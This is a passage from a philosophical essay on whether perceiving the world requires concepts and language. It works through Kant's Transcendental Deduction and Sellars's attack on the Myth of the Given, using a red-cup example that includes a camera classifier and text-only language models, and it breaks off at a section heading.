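# Does perceiving the world require concepts and language? The philosophical argument and its bearing on AI

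## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

Philosophers have long disputed what part thought plays in perception. Many, from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell in the twentieth, have held that whatever a person perceives, they already perceive as something, such as a cup, red, or within reach. They reject the common picture in which the eyes first deliver the world and the mind then interprets it. If perceiving something as a cup requires concepts, and if concepts require language, then a creature without language does not perceive the world at all.

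Suppose a red cup stands on a table. An adult, a one-year-old who cannot yet say "cup", and a dog all look at it. A thermostat hangs on the opposite wall. A camera feeds pictures to image-recognition software, which puts this one into category 41, labelled "cup" by engineers. A language model trained only on text, with no camera or microphone, answers questions about the cup after someone types that there is a red cup on the table. Which of these six perceive the cup?

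Nearly everyone will say that the adult perceives, but few will say the same of the thermostat. Whether the cases in between perceive depends on what perceiving is.

### The terms

Sensation is the effect of the world on a sense organ or a sensor, before any recognition takes place. Light from the cup changes cells in the eyes of the adult, the child and the dog, and it changes the charge on the camera's chip. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* uses the word differently, for the conscious feel that goes with perceiving.) Perception is awareness of things in the world through the senses. The dispute is over what perception requires beyond sensation.

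A concept is a general way of thinking of something, such as red, cup or cause, that a thinker can use again in other thoughts and inferences. Someone who has the concept cup can use it to think about this cup, one left at the office, or cups in general, as in the thought that cups break. Most claims about concepts are disputed, but Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe the claim that they are the building blocks of thoughts as relatively uncontroversial.

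A mental state has content when it presents the world as being some way, so that the state can be accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares content in this sense to the contents of a newspaper, meaning what its stories convey, rather than the contents of a bucket. The adult's experience conveys that a red thing with a round rim is about an arm's length in front of them. The experience would be inaccurate if the cup were white but lit by a red lamp, or if the adult were unknowingly looking into a mirror and the cup were behind them.

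A language is a shared system of words or signs that its users combine into sentences in order to make claims, deny them and give reasons for them. Using a language takes more than producing the right word at the right time. Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a person who reports "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same noise in front of red things. The parrot sorts its surroundings reliably, but so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The parrot doesn't understand that being red rules out being green, or that whatever is scarlet is red. The label on category 41 is in much the same position, since it means something to the engineers but not to the system.

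Perceiving the cup also differs from judging something about it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer who knows this judges them equal but still sees them as unequal. Perceiving also differs from knowing. Someone fooled by a straight stick that looks bent in water perceives the stick but does not know its shape. Whether perceiving must be conscious is harder to settle. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong thought it need not be, and gave the example of a driver who has "switched off" on a motorway at night but still follows the road. He also cited people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing on one side but can reliably report shapes there. Others would not call either case perception. The word "awareness" in the definition above leaves the question open, and the argument that only language users perceive the world does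 not depend on the answer.

### The argument

1. To perceive the world, and not merely be affected by it, is to take something as being some way.
2. To take something as being some way is to use a concept.
3. To have concepts is to have a language.

Conclusion: only a language user perceives the world.

No single philosopher states the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction, and it joins steps that different people defended for different purposes.

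The comparison with a thermostat gives the best reason to accept premise 1. Something has to distinguish the adult from the thermostat, and a natural candidate is that the adult takes the cup to be some way and could be wrong about it. The most famous precursor of premise 2 is Kant's remark that intuitions, the senses' immediate representations of particular things, are blind without concepts. The idea is that to take this cup as red is to class it with other red things, and we use concepts to class things together.

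Premise 3 belongs to an old tradition that Preston, in *Introduction*, calls lingualism and traces back to Plato's *Theaetetus*. Its boldest modern version is the "psychological nominalism" of Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which holds that all awareness of kinds, facts and even particular things is "a linguistic affair". Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Roskies sets out in *Davidson's Master Argument*: a creature with any thoughts must have beliefs, a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief, and only a language user has that concept. Roskies rejects the argument because no single reading of "concept of belief" makes the last two steps both true. If the concept is the rich one that psychologists test for, the understanding that other people can have false beliefs, then most two-year-olds lack it, although they talk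 and plainly have beliefs. If it is only a sense that the world may differ from how one took it to be, then infants who cannot speak seem to have it, since they are surprised when events violate their expectations.

The reconstructed argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the dog perceives the cup must reject a premise. The example leaves open which one, because the dog might see the cup without taking it as anything, take it as something without using a concept, or have concepts but no words.

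The word "concept" is another weak point, because it has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Ayers notes in *Sense Experience, Concepts and Content* that it has several technical uses, tied more or less closely to judgement and reasoning. If having a concept is just being able to sort things flexibly, premise 2 is close to trivial and premise 3 looks false, because dogs sort things. Brandom holds instead that having a concept means mastering what follows from applying it and what it follows from, so that nobody can have only one. On that view premise 3 looks much better, but premise 2 becomes a strong claim about what it takes to see a cup as red, and it needs a separate argument. Some of the reasoning's appeal may come from switching between the two senses.

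### What is left when a premise goes

Conceptualism is the view that perceptual experience has its content only through concepts the perceiver has. Without premise 3, it does not imply that perception requires language. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn held a view of this kind. He thought that no perceiver, including an animal or an infant, can see a thing without some knowledge in terms of which it sees that thing, though the knowledge and the seeing may arise together. On this view, the dog could see the cup as something to drink from without having our concept of a cup, let alone the word.

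Nonconceptualism rejects premise 2 and holds that things can look some way to a creature that has no concept for the way they look. Its defenders start from the rule that we should describe what people think using only concepts they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls this the conceptual constraint. For example, it would be wrong to use the vocabulary of particle physics to report someone's belief that the car is in the driveway. Nonconceptualists accept this rule for beliefs but not for perception. They think the cup can look round to the one-year-old even if the child has no concept of roundness.

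Tyler Burge has worked out the most detailed version. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge puts the border between sensation and perception at what psychologists call constancies, which are capacities to represent a thing or property as the same while the stimulation from it varies. When the cup is turned, the image of its rim on the retina goes from a circle to an ellipse, yet the rim still looks round. When the lamp is dimmed, the cup still looks red. To explain a state like that, scientists have to mention the cup and whether the state represents it accurately. To explain the thermostat, they need only the temperature at its surface, and talk of accuracy adds nothing. Burge grants that perception groups things by kind and property, but denies that this makes it conceptual, because a concept can also be used in thoughts that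 aren't about a present scene, such as the thought that cats are mammals. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, argues that Burge has not secured the distinction between sensation and perception.

Some philosophers reject only half of premise 2. Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, propose that people perceive colours, shapes and sounds without concepts, but use concepts to perceive a dog as a dog or a train as a train. The child could then perceive the cup's redness but might not be able to perceive the cup as a cup.

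Without premise 1, perception requires little. If perceiving is only detecting, meaning that inner states vary reliably with things outside, then it involves no taking-as, and an eye differs from a light meter only in complexity. Burge criticises Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan for erasing the line between sensation and perception. They still allow for some error by tying it to biological function, so that a state is in error when it fails to do what it evolved to do. Burge replies that being accurate is not the same as being useful. An animal whose predator alarm goes off too often may be better off for it, if the false alarms keep it strong and quick.

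A less deflationary way to deny premise 1 starts from ordinary seeing. A daydreamer walking down a shopping street must see the bus stops and litter bins to avoid walking into them, but may not see that a bus stop is blue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "simple seeing" and extends it to wasps. Charles Travis goes further, holding that experience never represents anything as being some way. On his view, experience presents the surroundings, and the perceiver then takes them to be one way or another. Kant's heirs say perception cannot happen in that order.

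| Position | What perceiving the cup requires | Who passes |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises | Taking it as something, with a concept and a language | The adult |
| Without premise 3 | Taking it as something, with a concept | The adult; the child and the dog if they have concepts |
| Without premise 2 | Taking it as something, accurately or not | The adult, the child, the dog; the camera is open to dispute |
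| Without premise 1 (detection) | An inner state that varies reliably with it | The adult, the child, the dog, the camera |

The thermostat fails even the last test, since it detects the temperature of the air. The text-only model isn't in any row either, but a strict detection theorist has to explain why it doesn't detect the cup, since the cup caused somebody to type a sentence and the sentence caused a change in the model.

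One can also keep the premises and soften the conclusion by giving "perceive" a special sense. According to Tumulty's *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons* (2008), McDowell attributes "experience" only to rational animals, yet "would not dream" of suggesting that a dog does not see objects. He reserves "experience" for the kind of perceiving that can give a thinker a reason. If "perceive" is read the same way, the argument does not imply that dogs cannot see, and its conclusion is much less shocking.

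### Influence, constitution and precondition

The abstract of Davidson's *Seeing through Language* (1997) begins "We see the world through language" and goes on to ask how to understand the metaphor. The slogan could mean at least three things. One is that words influence perception. For example, learning the word "burgundy" might make a person quicker to notice that two dark reds differ. Another is that concepts are part of perception, which is what premise 2 amounts to. The strongest is that nobody can perceive anything without language.

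The influence claim can be true while the other two are false. The person who learned "burgundy" could already see both reds, and a word can hardly sharpen a perception that was not there. So an experiment in which a word changes what people notice does not directly support the view that creatures without words notice nothing. Conversely, language might be necessary for perceiving even if it makes no difference which language one speaks. In that case, speakers of every language would see the same colours.

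Something can also be required for a thing without being part of it, as an oven is for a loaf of bread. In 2000, Riki Heck drew a related distinction between two claims. The first is that a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to describe its content. The second is that the state's content is of a different kind from the content of a belief. Most arguments for nonconceptualism directly support only the first claim. José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the two claims can be kept separate, because the obvious explanation of why perceptions need no concepts, when beliefs do, is that their contents differ in kind.

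### Two machines that fail in opposite ways

The stock examples of responding without understanding used to be thermostats and parrots, and there was little pressure to say that a thermostat perceived anything. Computers have supplied harder cases. A text-only language model can say that a scarlet cup is red and that a red cup is not green, which is what Brandom found missing in the parrot. *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that a sufficiently powerful learning system exposed to language, biological or artificial, learns a compressed model of the world. Whether that amounts to having concepts is disputed, but the model has words and lacks senses. It resembles the deaf person in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who is told that music is playing next door and may well believe it without hearing it.

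The camera has the opposite problem. Light from the cup reaches it, and if its software still assigns the cup to category 41 when the lamp dims and the cup turns, this somewhat resembles perceptual constancy. But the system itself makes no claims or inferences based on that category.

So the argument seems to rule out both machines, but on different grounds. The camera fails the three premises because it has no language. If the text-only model's use of words counts as having a language, the premises don't rule it out, but the definition of perception as awareness by means of the senses still does. The premises state only what perceiving requires, so they don't imply that having both senses and language is enough. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, has a camera's input and a great many words. Someone who wants to credit it with perceiving the cup still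 has to show that its words depend on its images in the right way, and the three premises offer no test for that.

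## Kant: intuitions, concepts and the perception of objects

Premise 2 rests on the idea that a perceiver needs concepts to take a thing as being some way. Immanuel Kant gave the classic defence of this idea in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he asked what must be true of a mind for it to know anything about objects. He rewrote large parts of the book for a second edition in 1787. Scholars cite pages of the first edition as A and the second as B, so "A51/B75" marks a passage that appears in both.

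In Kant's view, human knowledge draws on two capacities, sensibility and understanding. Sensibility is receptive, in that we come to have intuitions of things when they act on us. The understanding is our active capacity to produce concepts and judge with them. In a passage in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant*, he defines an intuition as singular and immediately related to its object, and a concept as related to its object through a mark that many things can share. Seeing a red cup on the table relates someone immediately to that one cup, while the concept *red* relates to the cup only through a feature it shares with cherries and tomatoes.

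Whatever we sense, we sense as being somewhere or happening at some time. Kant held that space and time are the forms of human sensibility itself, not concepts that we apply afterwards.

Kant held that knowledge requires both capacities: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind" (A51/B75). The first half is fairly clear. We can think of a cup that never cools, but the thought alone doesn't show that such a thing could exist. The second half inspired premise 2 and is harder to interpret. A blind intuition could be one that presents nothing at all, or one that presents something the perceiver cannot yet turn into knowledge.

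### From impressions to an object

Kant defended the claim about concepts in a chapter he called the Transcendental Deduction. He borrowed "deduction" from lawyers, who used it for a proof that someone has a right to something. We can justify using the concept of a cup by pointing to cups, but we can't justify the concept of cause this way. When a cup falls and breaks, we see the fall and then the breakage, but we don't see that the breakage had to follow. Kant argued that we are entitled to apply such a concept to the things around us because experience of objects would be impossible without it.

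Someone who looks over a red cup from rim to base, picks it up and taps it receives impressions of red, a curve, coolness and a ringing sound one after another. Nothing in any of these impressions connects it to the others. Kant concludes that their combination "can never come to us through the senses", so anyone who finds the redness and the curve combined in the cup must first have combined them. He calls this act of combining synthesis.

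Synthesis also needs a single subject to carry it out. If one person saw only the red and another felt only the curve, neither would be aware of a red, curved thing. Kant expresses this requirement by saying that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. He means that people must be able to bring their various impressions together as their own, not that they constantly think about themselves while looking at cups.

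For Kant, perceiving an object takes more than associating impressions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020) gives the example of someone who associates chicken soup with being ill because they have only ever eaten it when ill. The association depends on that person's history rather than on anything about soup. In Kant's own example, association alone would let someone report that they feel pressure whenever they hold up a body. "The body is heavy" is a claim about the body itself, and it is true or false whoever is lifting it.

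For Kant, perceiving an object means combining impressions in a way that the object determines, regardless of the perceiver's habits. At B137 he defines an object as "that in whose concept the manifold of a given intuition is united", where the manifold is the variety of items that the senses supply. In thinking of one cup, the perceiver takes the red, the curve and the ringing to belong together and the hum of the fridge to be separate.

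Kant derives the rules for combining from judgement, which already combines in this way, since a judgement claims that things belong together in fact. He argues that the same function unifies both a judgement and an intuition. He therefore matches each of the twelve logical forms of judgement on his list with a category, by which he means a concept of an object in general. Judgements like "the cup is red" correspond to the category of substance, a thing that has properties. Judgements like "if the cup falls, it breaks" correspond to cause and effect. In logic, either term can be the subject, as in "all bodies are divisible" and "something divisible is a body", but thinking of a body as a substance means always treating it as the thing and divisibility as its property.

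Kant doesn't think we perform synthesis deliberately. He attributes it to the imagination, which he calls a "blind but indispensable function of the soul", one we seldom notice. But he holds that synthesis must conform to the categories to yield knowledge of an object.

### The house and the ship

Kant applies the argument to the category of cause by comparing two scenes. In the first, someone looks over a house from the roof down to the ground floor. The views come one after another, yet nobody concludes that the roof existed before the ground floor. In the second, the same person watches a ship go downstream, seeing it higher up the river and then lower down. Again one view follows another, but this time the viewer takes the ship itself to have changed position in that order.

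The order of the views can't explain the difference, because a slow pan down the house and a film of the ship are both ordered sequences of frames. The viewer also can't check the views against time itself, because nobody perceives time with a date attached to each state of things.

Kant points out that the viewer could have looked at the house in a different order, starting with the ground floor or going from right to left. But they could not have seen the ship downstream first and upstream afterwards, because the event fixes the order. Kant argues that treating an order as fixed means treating the later state as following by a rule from something in the situation before it, and so as an effect. Seeing the ship move, as opposed to having one view of a ship after another, therefore already involves the concept of cause. The earlier situation only has to contain some condition, such as the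 current, from which the later position follows, so the ship's first position doesn't have to be the cause of its second.

In a separate discussion at B162, Kant argues that perceiving the house also involves a category, that of magnitude, because anyone who takes in its shape in effect draws it, adding part to like part within one space.

Kant's move from a fixed order to a cause is open to challenge. If the ship sailed downstream and the viewer watched it do so, the views had to come in that order. But this is a necessity about the views, and it would hold even if the ship's movement had no cause. Kant can reply that the objection assumes the ship moved, when the question was how a viewer with only successive views could be aware of that. The reply has some force, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the viewer must somehow distinguish changes in the ship from changes in their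 own view of it. Kant needs more argument to show that the viewer can do this only by treating every event as the effect of a cause.

### "Cause" and "cup"

Kant's argument concerns the categories, and he thought people acquire most other concepts quite differently. Connolly explains in *Which Kantian Conceptualism (or Nonconceptualism)?* that empirical concepts such as house and bird come from the senses. People form them by noticing what several things of the same kind have in common. A child gets the concept cup from seeing cups, so it would be odd if the child needed the concept to see its first cup.

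The Scottish philosopher David Hume had given a similar account of cause. People see one kind of event follow another many times, come to expect the second after the first, and mistake the strength of their expectation for a necessity in things. Kant objected that to notice that breakages regularly follow falls, a person must already perceive falls and breakages as events, and the ship example was meant to show that this takes the concept of cause. He allowed that experience can make the concept clear to us, but only because we have been using it all along. He added that repetition supports at most the claim that one thing usually follows another, while the concept of cause implies that it must.

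Kant also rejected the view that the categories are simply built into us. He argued that if we merely had a fixed disposition to link events as causes and effects, we could say that we can't help thinking this way, but not that the fall and the breakage are really connected.

Because empirical concepts and the categories are so different, a result about one settles little about the other. Connolly points out that philosophers outside Kant scholarship mostly argue over whether perception requires empirical concepts. If an experiment showed that one-year-olds see cups without having the concept of a cup, Kant could accept the result, because the children might still be using the category of substance to see one thing with several properties. His argument about the categories, if it succeeds, also doesn't show that anyone needs the concept of a cup to see one, or even to pick it out from the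 table behind it.

### Did Kant allow perception without concepts?

Scholars still dispute whether Kant thought people need the categories to have intuitions at all, or only to gain knowledge from them. Some early readers, including Hegel in 1802, doubted that sensibility and understanding could be as independent as Kant made them sound.

Conceptualists such as John McDowell, who uses Kant to explain how perception can give us reasons for beliefs, can appeal to B137, where Kant says that representations relate to an object only through the unity of consciousness. If that unity depends on the categories, an intuition without concepts would not represent any object. Conceptualists also cite B161, where Kant concludes that "the synthesis through which even perception becomes possible, is subject to the categories". They argue that the whole Deduction needs this reading because Kant promised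 to show that the categories apply to whatever our senses may encounter. If we could see objects without the categories, his proof would seem incomplete.

Nonconceptualists start from a passage at A89–91/B122–123. Before giving his argument, Kant remarks that appearances might conceivably be so confused that nothing in them matched the concept of cause. They would still present objects to us, he writes, "for intuition in no way requires the functions of thought". Conceptualists can answer that Kant is setting up the problem here, and that the rest of the chapter rules this possibility out. That reply explains why he imagines such confusion, but it explains less well why he supports the point with a claim about intuition that he states without qualification and never retracts.

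Nonconceptualists also have a reply about B161. McLear (2014), in *The Kantian (Non)-Conceptualism Debate*, notes that Kant uses "perception" there as a technical term for being conscious of the various things an intuition contains, such as the parts of a house. "Experience" is more demanding still, since Kant uses it to mean knowledge that connects one perception with another. Even if both require the categories, a person might have an intuition without them, and having an intuition may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by seeing something.

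Kant says that intuitions without concepts are "blind" (A51/B75). Robert Hanna and Lucy Allais point out that a blind intuition is still an intuition, so Kant may mean only that it can't yield knowledge by itself. Allais adds that Kant defines an intuition as an immediate representation of a particular thing, so sensibility must provide such representations without concepts. Connolly, who favours a conceptualist reading, agrees that the line doesn't settle the dispute.

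A nonconceptualist can also accept the Deduction's conclusion that the categories apply to everything we see, but deny that we must use the categories to see it. Similarly, every cup has a mass, but nobody needs the concept of mass to see a cup. The comparison is imperfect, because Kant thinks objects conform to the categories as a result of how our own minds combine what the senses provide. But it shows that even if objects must fall under certain concepts, it doesn't automatically follow that a perceiver must use those concepts.

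McLear draws a further argument from Kant's account of space. According to Kant, we represent a single space and mark off regions within it, rather than building it up from regions. Synthesis assembles a whole from its parts, so it can't produce our basic representation of space. Conceptualists reply with a footnote at B160–161, where Kant seems to say that the unity of space does presuppose a synthesis. The scholar Lorne Falkenstein complains that the footnote's wording is murky enough to support almost any reading.

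### The ox and the man who sees a house

Kant's remarks about animals look like the best evidence against the conceptualist reading. He was clear that animals have no understanding, and so no concepts. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy documents that in various lectures and notes he credited them with intuitions, and with consciousness that lets them tell one object from another. Animals could not have intuitions if intuition required the understanding. He described them as acquainted with objects, though without knowledge of them. In a letter of 1789 he suggested that an animal could be conscious of individual representations but not of their unity. In an early essay he described an ox that sees the gate of its yard but can't see it as a gate.

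These texts don't settle the question. Many come from lectures and notes, and some scholars doubt that Kant held the same view throughout his career. Conceptualists can also reply that having reason may change what it is to sense something, so that a person's intuitions and an ox's are different kinds of state. Kant could then consistently hold that ours depend on the understanding and the ox's do not. But a conceptualist who gives this reply can no longer claim that perception in general requires concepts, and premise 2 depends on that general claim.

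In the *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook based on his lectures, Kant describes a "savage" who sees a house in the distance and doesn't know what it is for. The man has the same object before him as someone who knows it is a dwelling, but he has a "mere intuition", while the other person has both an intuition and a concept.

Hanna reads this as a case of seeing without concepts. Connolly objects that the man lacks the concept "house" but might still see the thing as an object, and "object" is a concept too. Connolly makes the same reply to Peter Rohs, who distinguishes seeing an apple from seeing that it is an apple. A nonconceptualist would need a case of somebody who sees a thing without seeing it as anything at all, which is hard to imagine.

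Connolly's reply works for the man, who has plenty of concepts, but less well for the ox. Connolly suggests that the ox, too, may see the gate as an object, even if not as a gate. But Kant denied that animals have any concepts. So if the ox sees the gate as an object, it takes the gate as something without using a concept, and premise 2 is false. We could save premise 2 by granting the ox the concept of an object, but we would then have to abandon Kant's view of animals.

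### Readings in between

Several scholars read Kant as requiring something less than full concept use for perception. Hannah Ginsborg argues that a perceiver can combine impressions without already having a concept, as long as they sense that the impressions ought to go together that way. A child who groups a new cup with ones seen earlier might feel that the grouping is fitting, and could acquire the concept cup this way. McLear reports that both camps have criticized Ginsborg's proposal. The proposal would ease the conflict with Kant's remarks on animals only if an ox can have a sense of what is fitting.

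Stefanie Grüne holds that perception involves concepts, but she requires less for their use. On her reading, which Zöller (2013) mentions in *Not Seeing and Seeing Nothing*, blind intuitions involve "dark" concepts, which operate before the perceiver is conscious of them. Béatrice Longuenesse goes further and holds that the mind unifies space and time before it uses any concepts, though she still attributes the unity to the intellect. P. F. Strawson's reading is more demanding, since it makes a judgement part of the intuition itself. That is hard to reconcile with a 1791 letter in which Kant denies that intuitions relate to objects through acts of judgement.

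The labels "conceptualist" and "nonconceptualist" fit Longuenesse's reading awkwardly, because she holds that intuitions depend on the intellect but not on concepts. In the last decade or so, some scholars have therefore distinguished instead between "intellectualists", who hold that intuition depends in some way on the intellect, and "sensibilists", who hold that at least some intuitions don't. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article revised in January 2025, scholars have not settled several of the main points in dispute. Karl Schafer and others have recently proposed that the senses serve knowledge in a rational being, and so have a different purpose than they do in an animal. Critics doubt that this is Kant's view, or that it differs much from the claim that reason transforms sensation.

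Hanna and McDowell agree that an intuition has content, meaning it can be correct or incorrect, but disagree over whether that content is conceptual. McLear argues, more radically, that Kant would reject the assumption they share. Kant held that truth and error lie in judgements about an object, not in the intuition of it. Someone who sees a straight stick look bent in water makes a mistake only if they judge that it is bent. On this reading, having an intuition of the cup does not in itself involve taking it to be any particular way. Kant would then resemble Charles Travis, who thinks experience presents our surroundings without representing them as being some way. If intuition counts as perception, Kant would reject the first premise, though the second might still be true of everything that comes after intuition.

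### From categories to premise 2

Kant's support for premise 2 is clearest in his example of the ship. He gives good reason to think that a viewer who is aware of a moving ship, and not just of changing views, must combine the views in a way that isn't arbitrary. Premise 2 requires the further claim that combining them in this way is using a concept.

Having argued that the senses do not combine anything, Kant quickly assigns all combining to the understanding. He does this partly as a matter of terminology, since the power to combine needs a name of its own, "to be distinguished from sensibility". But the senses and the understanding may not be the only candidates. The perceptual constancies that Tyler Burge emphasises, which keep the rim of a turned cup looking round, also bring varying impressions together in a regular way. A creature might have these constancies without being able to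 think about roundness in general.

Kant could answer that such processes are only more elaborate association, and so show how impressions go together in a particular creature, not how things are. Burge would reply that the processes can represent the rim's shape correctly or incorrectly, which mere association can't. If Burge is correct, Kant has shown that perceiving objects requires more than sensation, but not that it requires concepts.

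Kant explained the fit between the categories and nature through his idealism, the view that we know things only as they appear to us, never as they are in themselves. Few philosophers now accept this view, but Westphal (2021), in *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories*, maintains that the Deduction is sound without it. Rejecting Kant's idealism may therefore not be enough to refute his case for concepts.

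Language plays no part in any of these steps. Kant derives the categories from forms of judgement, and he treats judging as something a mind does with its representations, whether or not it says anything. He mentions words in the Deduction at B140, but only to illustrate a merely subjective connection, since one person links a word with one thing and another links it with something else. To reach premise 3, one would have to add that only a creature with a language can judge. Kant's argument doesn't include that claim, and the philosophers who made language a condition of awareness, Sellars above all, had to argue for it separately.

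## Sellars: the argument that awareness needs language

Kant's argument left open whether a creature without words could judge. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89), an American philosopher, tried to settle the question in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", an essay he first gave as three lectures in London in March 1956. His claim about language came out of his attack on a theory about where knowledge begins.

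### What the Given was for

Suppose Anna believes that her brother is home because his cup is on the table. She knows the cup is his because it is red, and nobody else in the house has a red one. How does she know that it is red? If every belief needs support from another belief, her reasons either go on forever or circle back to where they started, and neither seems to justify anything. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge of the world comes from the senses, answered that Anna's reasons stop when she looks at the cup, because the senses supply something that needs no support and can support everything else. Sellars called this supposed foundation the Given and thought it was a myth.

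According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, the Given needs two features to end the regress. Its standing must not depend on anything else Anna knows, or the regress would continue. It must also be able to support other beliefs. Sellars argues that nothing has both features. A bare sensation of red doesn't depend on other knowledge, since a newborn can have one. But it can't support other beliefs, because a reason has to be something that can be true or false, like the claim that the cup is red, and a sensation isn't a claim. Anna's belief that the cup is red can support other beliefs, but Sellars argues that she can know this only if she already knows a good deal more.

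Sellars thought philosophers had wrongly assumed that knowledge nobody inferred can't depend on other knowledge. He accepted that people know some things without inferring them, as Anna does when she sees that the cup is red. His objection doesn't rely on the senses sometimes misleading us, and it applies equally to a Given that is only probably right.

### Sensing red and knowing that something is red

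Sellars began with a version of the Given that was popular in the early twentieth century. On this theory, someone who looks at a tomato is directly aware of a bulgy red patch, called a sense datum, whether or not a tomato is really there. They can be wrong about the tomato but supposedly not about the patch. Sellars points out that a patch is a thing, whereas what people know are facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. So the theorists had to explain how sensing a patch amounts to knowing a fact about it. He thought they were committed to three claims:

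- A. Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that the patch is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
- C. People do have to learn how to know facts such as "this is red".

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If sensing red brings knowledge, and newborns can sense red, then newborns can know that something is red without learning how (A and B exclude C). If newborns can sense red but can't yet know such facts, then sensing red doesn't bring knowledge (B and C exclude A). If sensing red brings knowledge, and people have to learn how to have that knowledge, then nobody can sense red until they have learned to (A and C exclude B).

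Giving up B would separate sense data from the tickles, itches and afterimages that most theorists took as familiar examples of them. Giving up C would contradict the empiricists' own belief that people learn to classify things. Sellars gives up A. He says a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing, or even seeming to see, that anything is red and triangular. He accepts that nobody could see that a thing is red without such sensations, but holds that they help cause this knowledge and are not evidence for it.

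Sellars also explains why A is tempting. Any case of seeing might be an illusion, and we can't tell from the experience alone whether it is. A sensation can't be mistaken, so it looks like a safer starting point. He replies that if it makes no sense to call a sensation incorrect, it makes no sense to call it correct either.

The three claims are a problem only for someone who accepts all of them. A rationalist such as Leibniz, who thought that some ideas are innate, could deny C. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, notes that Sellars also rejected innate concepts, but the inconsistency between the three claims is not an argument against such concepts. Twenty-five years after making the argument, Sellars allowed that some awareness is innate.

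### The tie shop

A defender of the Given might concede that Anna doesn't know from her senses alone that the cup is red, but insist that she does know from them that it looks red. Sellars answers with a story about John, who works in a necktie shop. John has learned colour words in the usual way but has only looked at things in good conditions. Then the shop installs electric lighting. John offers a customer, Jim, a tie that he calls green, and Jim takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John protests that they saw it was green. Jim replies that they can't have seen that, because it wasn't green.

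Next time, John stifles the impulse to say "It is green" and says "It is blue", which is a conclusion he has drawn rather than a report of what he sees. Later he learns to say "It looks green". Sellars thinks John has only learned to withhold his agreement from the claim that the tie is green, and has not discovered a new kind of fact, about how the tie looks, that is safer to report than its colour. When John sees a green tie in daylight, the tie evokes in him the claim that it is green, and Sellars treats this claim as part of the experience. Saying that John sees that the tie is green attributes the claim to him and endorses it, while saying that the tie looks green to him attributes the same claim without endorsing it.

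This account explains how appearances can be vague. In Brandom's example, a shape looks many-sided without looking as if it has any particular number of sides, such as 119. If John were inspecting a sense datum, the datum would have to have an exact number of sides. But he can claim that the shape has many sides without settling on a number.

If Sellars is right, nobody can build the concept of being green from the concept of looking green, because the concept of looking green already includes the concept of being green. A thing is green if and only if it would look green to a normal observer in standard conditions, but Sellars says this is because "standard conditions" means conditions in which things look the way they are. Someone with the concept of being green must also know how to check a colour, for example by taking a tie into daylight. So even the cautious report that something looks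 green depends on other knowledge.

Brandom grants that the story doesn't prove that "looks" talk must depend on "is" talk. The story offers an account of the two that he thinks Sellars found convincing enough to remove the temptation to treat looks as more basic. It also covers only what John needs in order to think or say that a tie looks green. A tie might still look green to a baby who can't think anything about how it looks. Sellars would deny this if every such experience contains a claim, but the story doesn't show that it does.

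### Psychological nominalism

If sensing red isn't enough for awareness that something is red, we need another account of that awareness. The empiricists John Locke, George Berkeley and David Hume disagreed about how people form general ideas such as colour or triangle. But Sellars points out that they all took for granted that awareness of completely specific kinds, such as one exact shade of crimson, comes with the sensation.

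Sellars reaches his own view by changing Hume's. Suppose that people become aware of red things as a kind by associating the word "red" with a group of similar things. If a child first had to notice that these things were similar, or that they were red, the child would be aware of something general before having a word for it, which would bring back the Given. Sellars therefore proposes that the association forms without any such noticing. The result is psychological nominalism, the view that even awareness of particular things depends on language.

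O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, points out that Sellars also used the name "psychological nominalism" for a different thesis, that we can explain thinking without supposing that minds are related to abstract entities such as redness. Someone could accept this thesis without holding that awareness depends on language.

Sellars allows that babies feel pain and sense colours before they learn a language. His main point is "the denial that there is any awareness of logical space" before then. Logical space is the system of things, kinds and facts in which the cup counts as red, and therefore as coloured and not green. He warns against picturing a child who is learning to talk as being like an adult "in a strange forest on a dark night", who dimly makes out the objects and only needs names for them. On that picture, the child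 would be aware of a world of coloured objects before learning the words.

Sellars thought that we don't know even our own sensations just by having them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains. He imagines a community whose members talk only about public things, until one of them, Jones, tries to explain why people sometimes act intelligently without speaking. Jones suggests that something like speech goes on inside them. He then proposes inner sensations to explain why people sometimes seem to see things that aren't there. With practice, his neighbours learn to report their own thoughts and sensations directly. They had sensations all along, but they weren't aware of them as sensations until they learned Jones's theory.

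Sellars argues, with good reason, that children can't get the concept of red by noticing that things are red, because noticing this already requires the concept. But it follows only that they must get the concept in some other way, and learning to use a word is one possibility. An animal can learn other responses, such as expecting red berries to be ripe, and Sellars needs to explain why learning these can't also give it the concept. To do so, he appeals to the difference between reporting something and merely reacting to it.

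### Thermometers, parrots and reports

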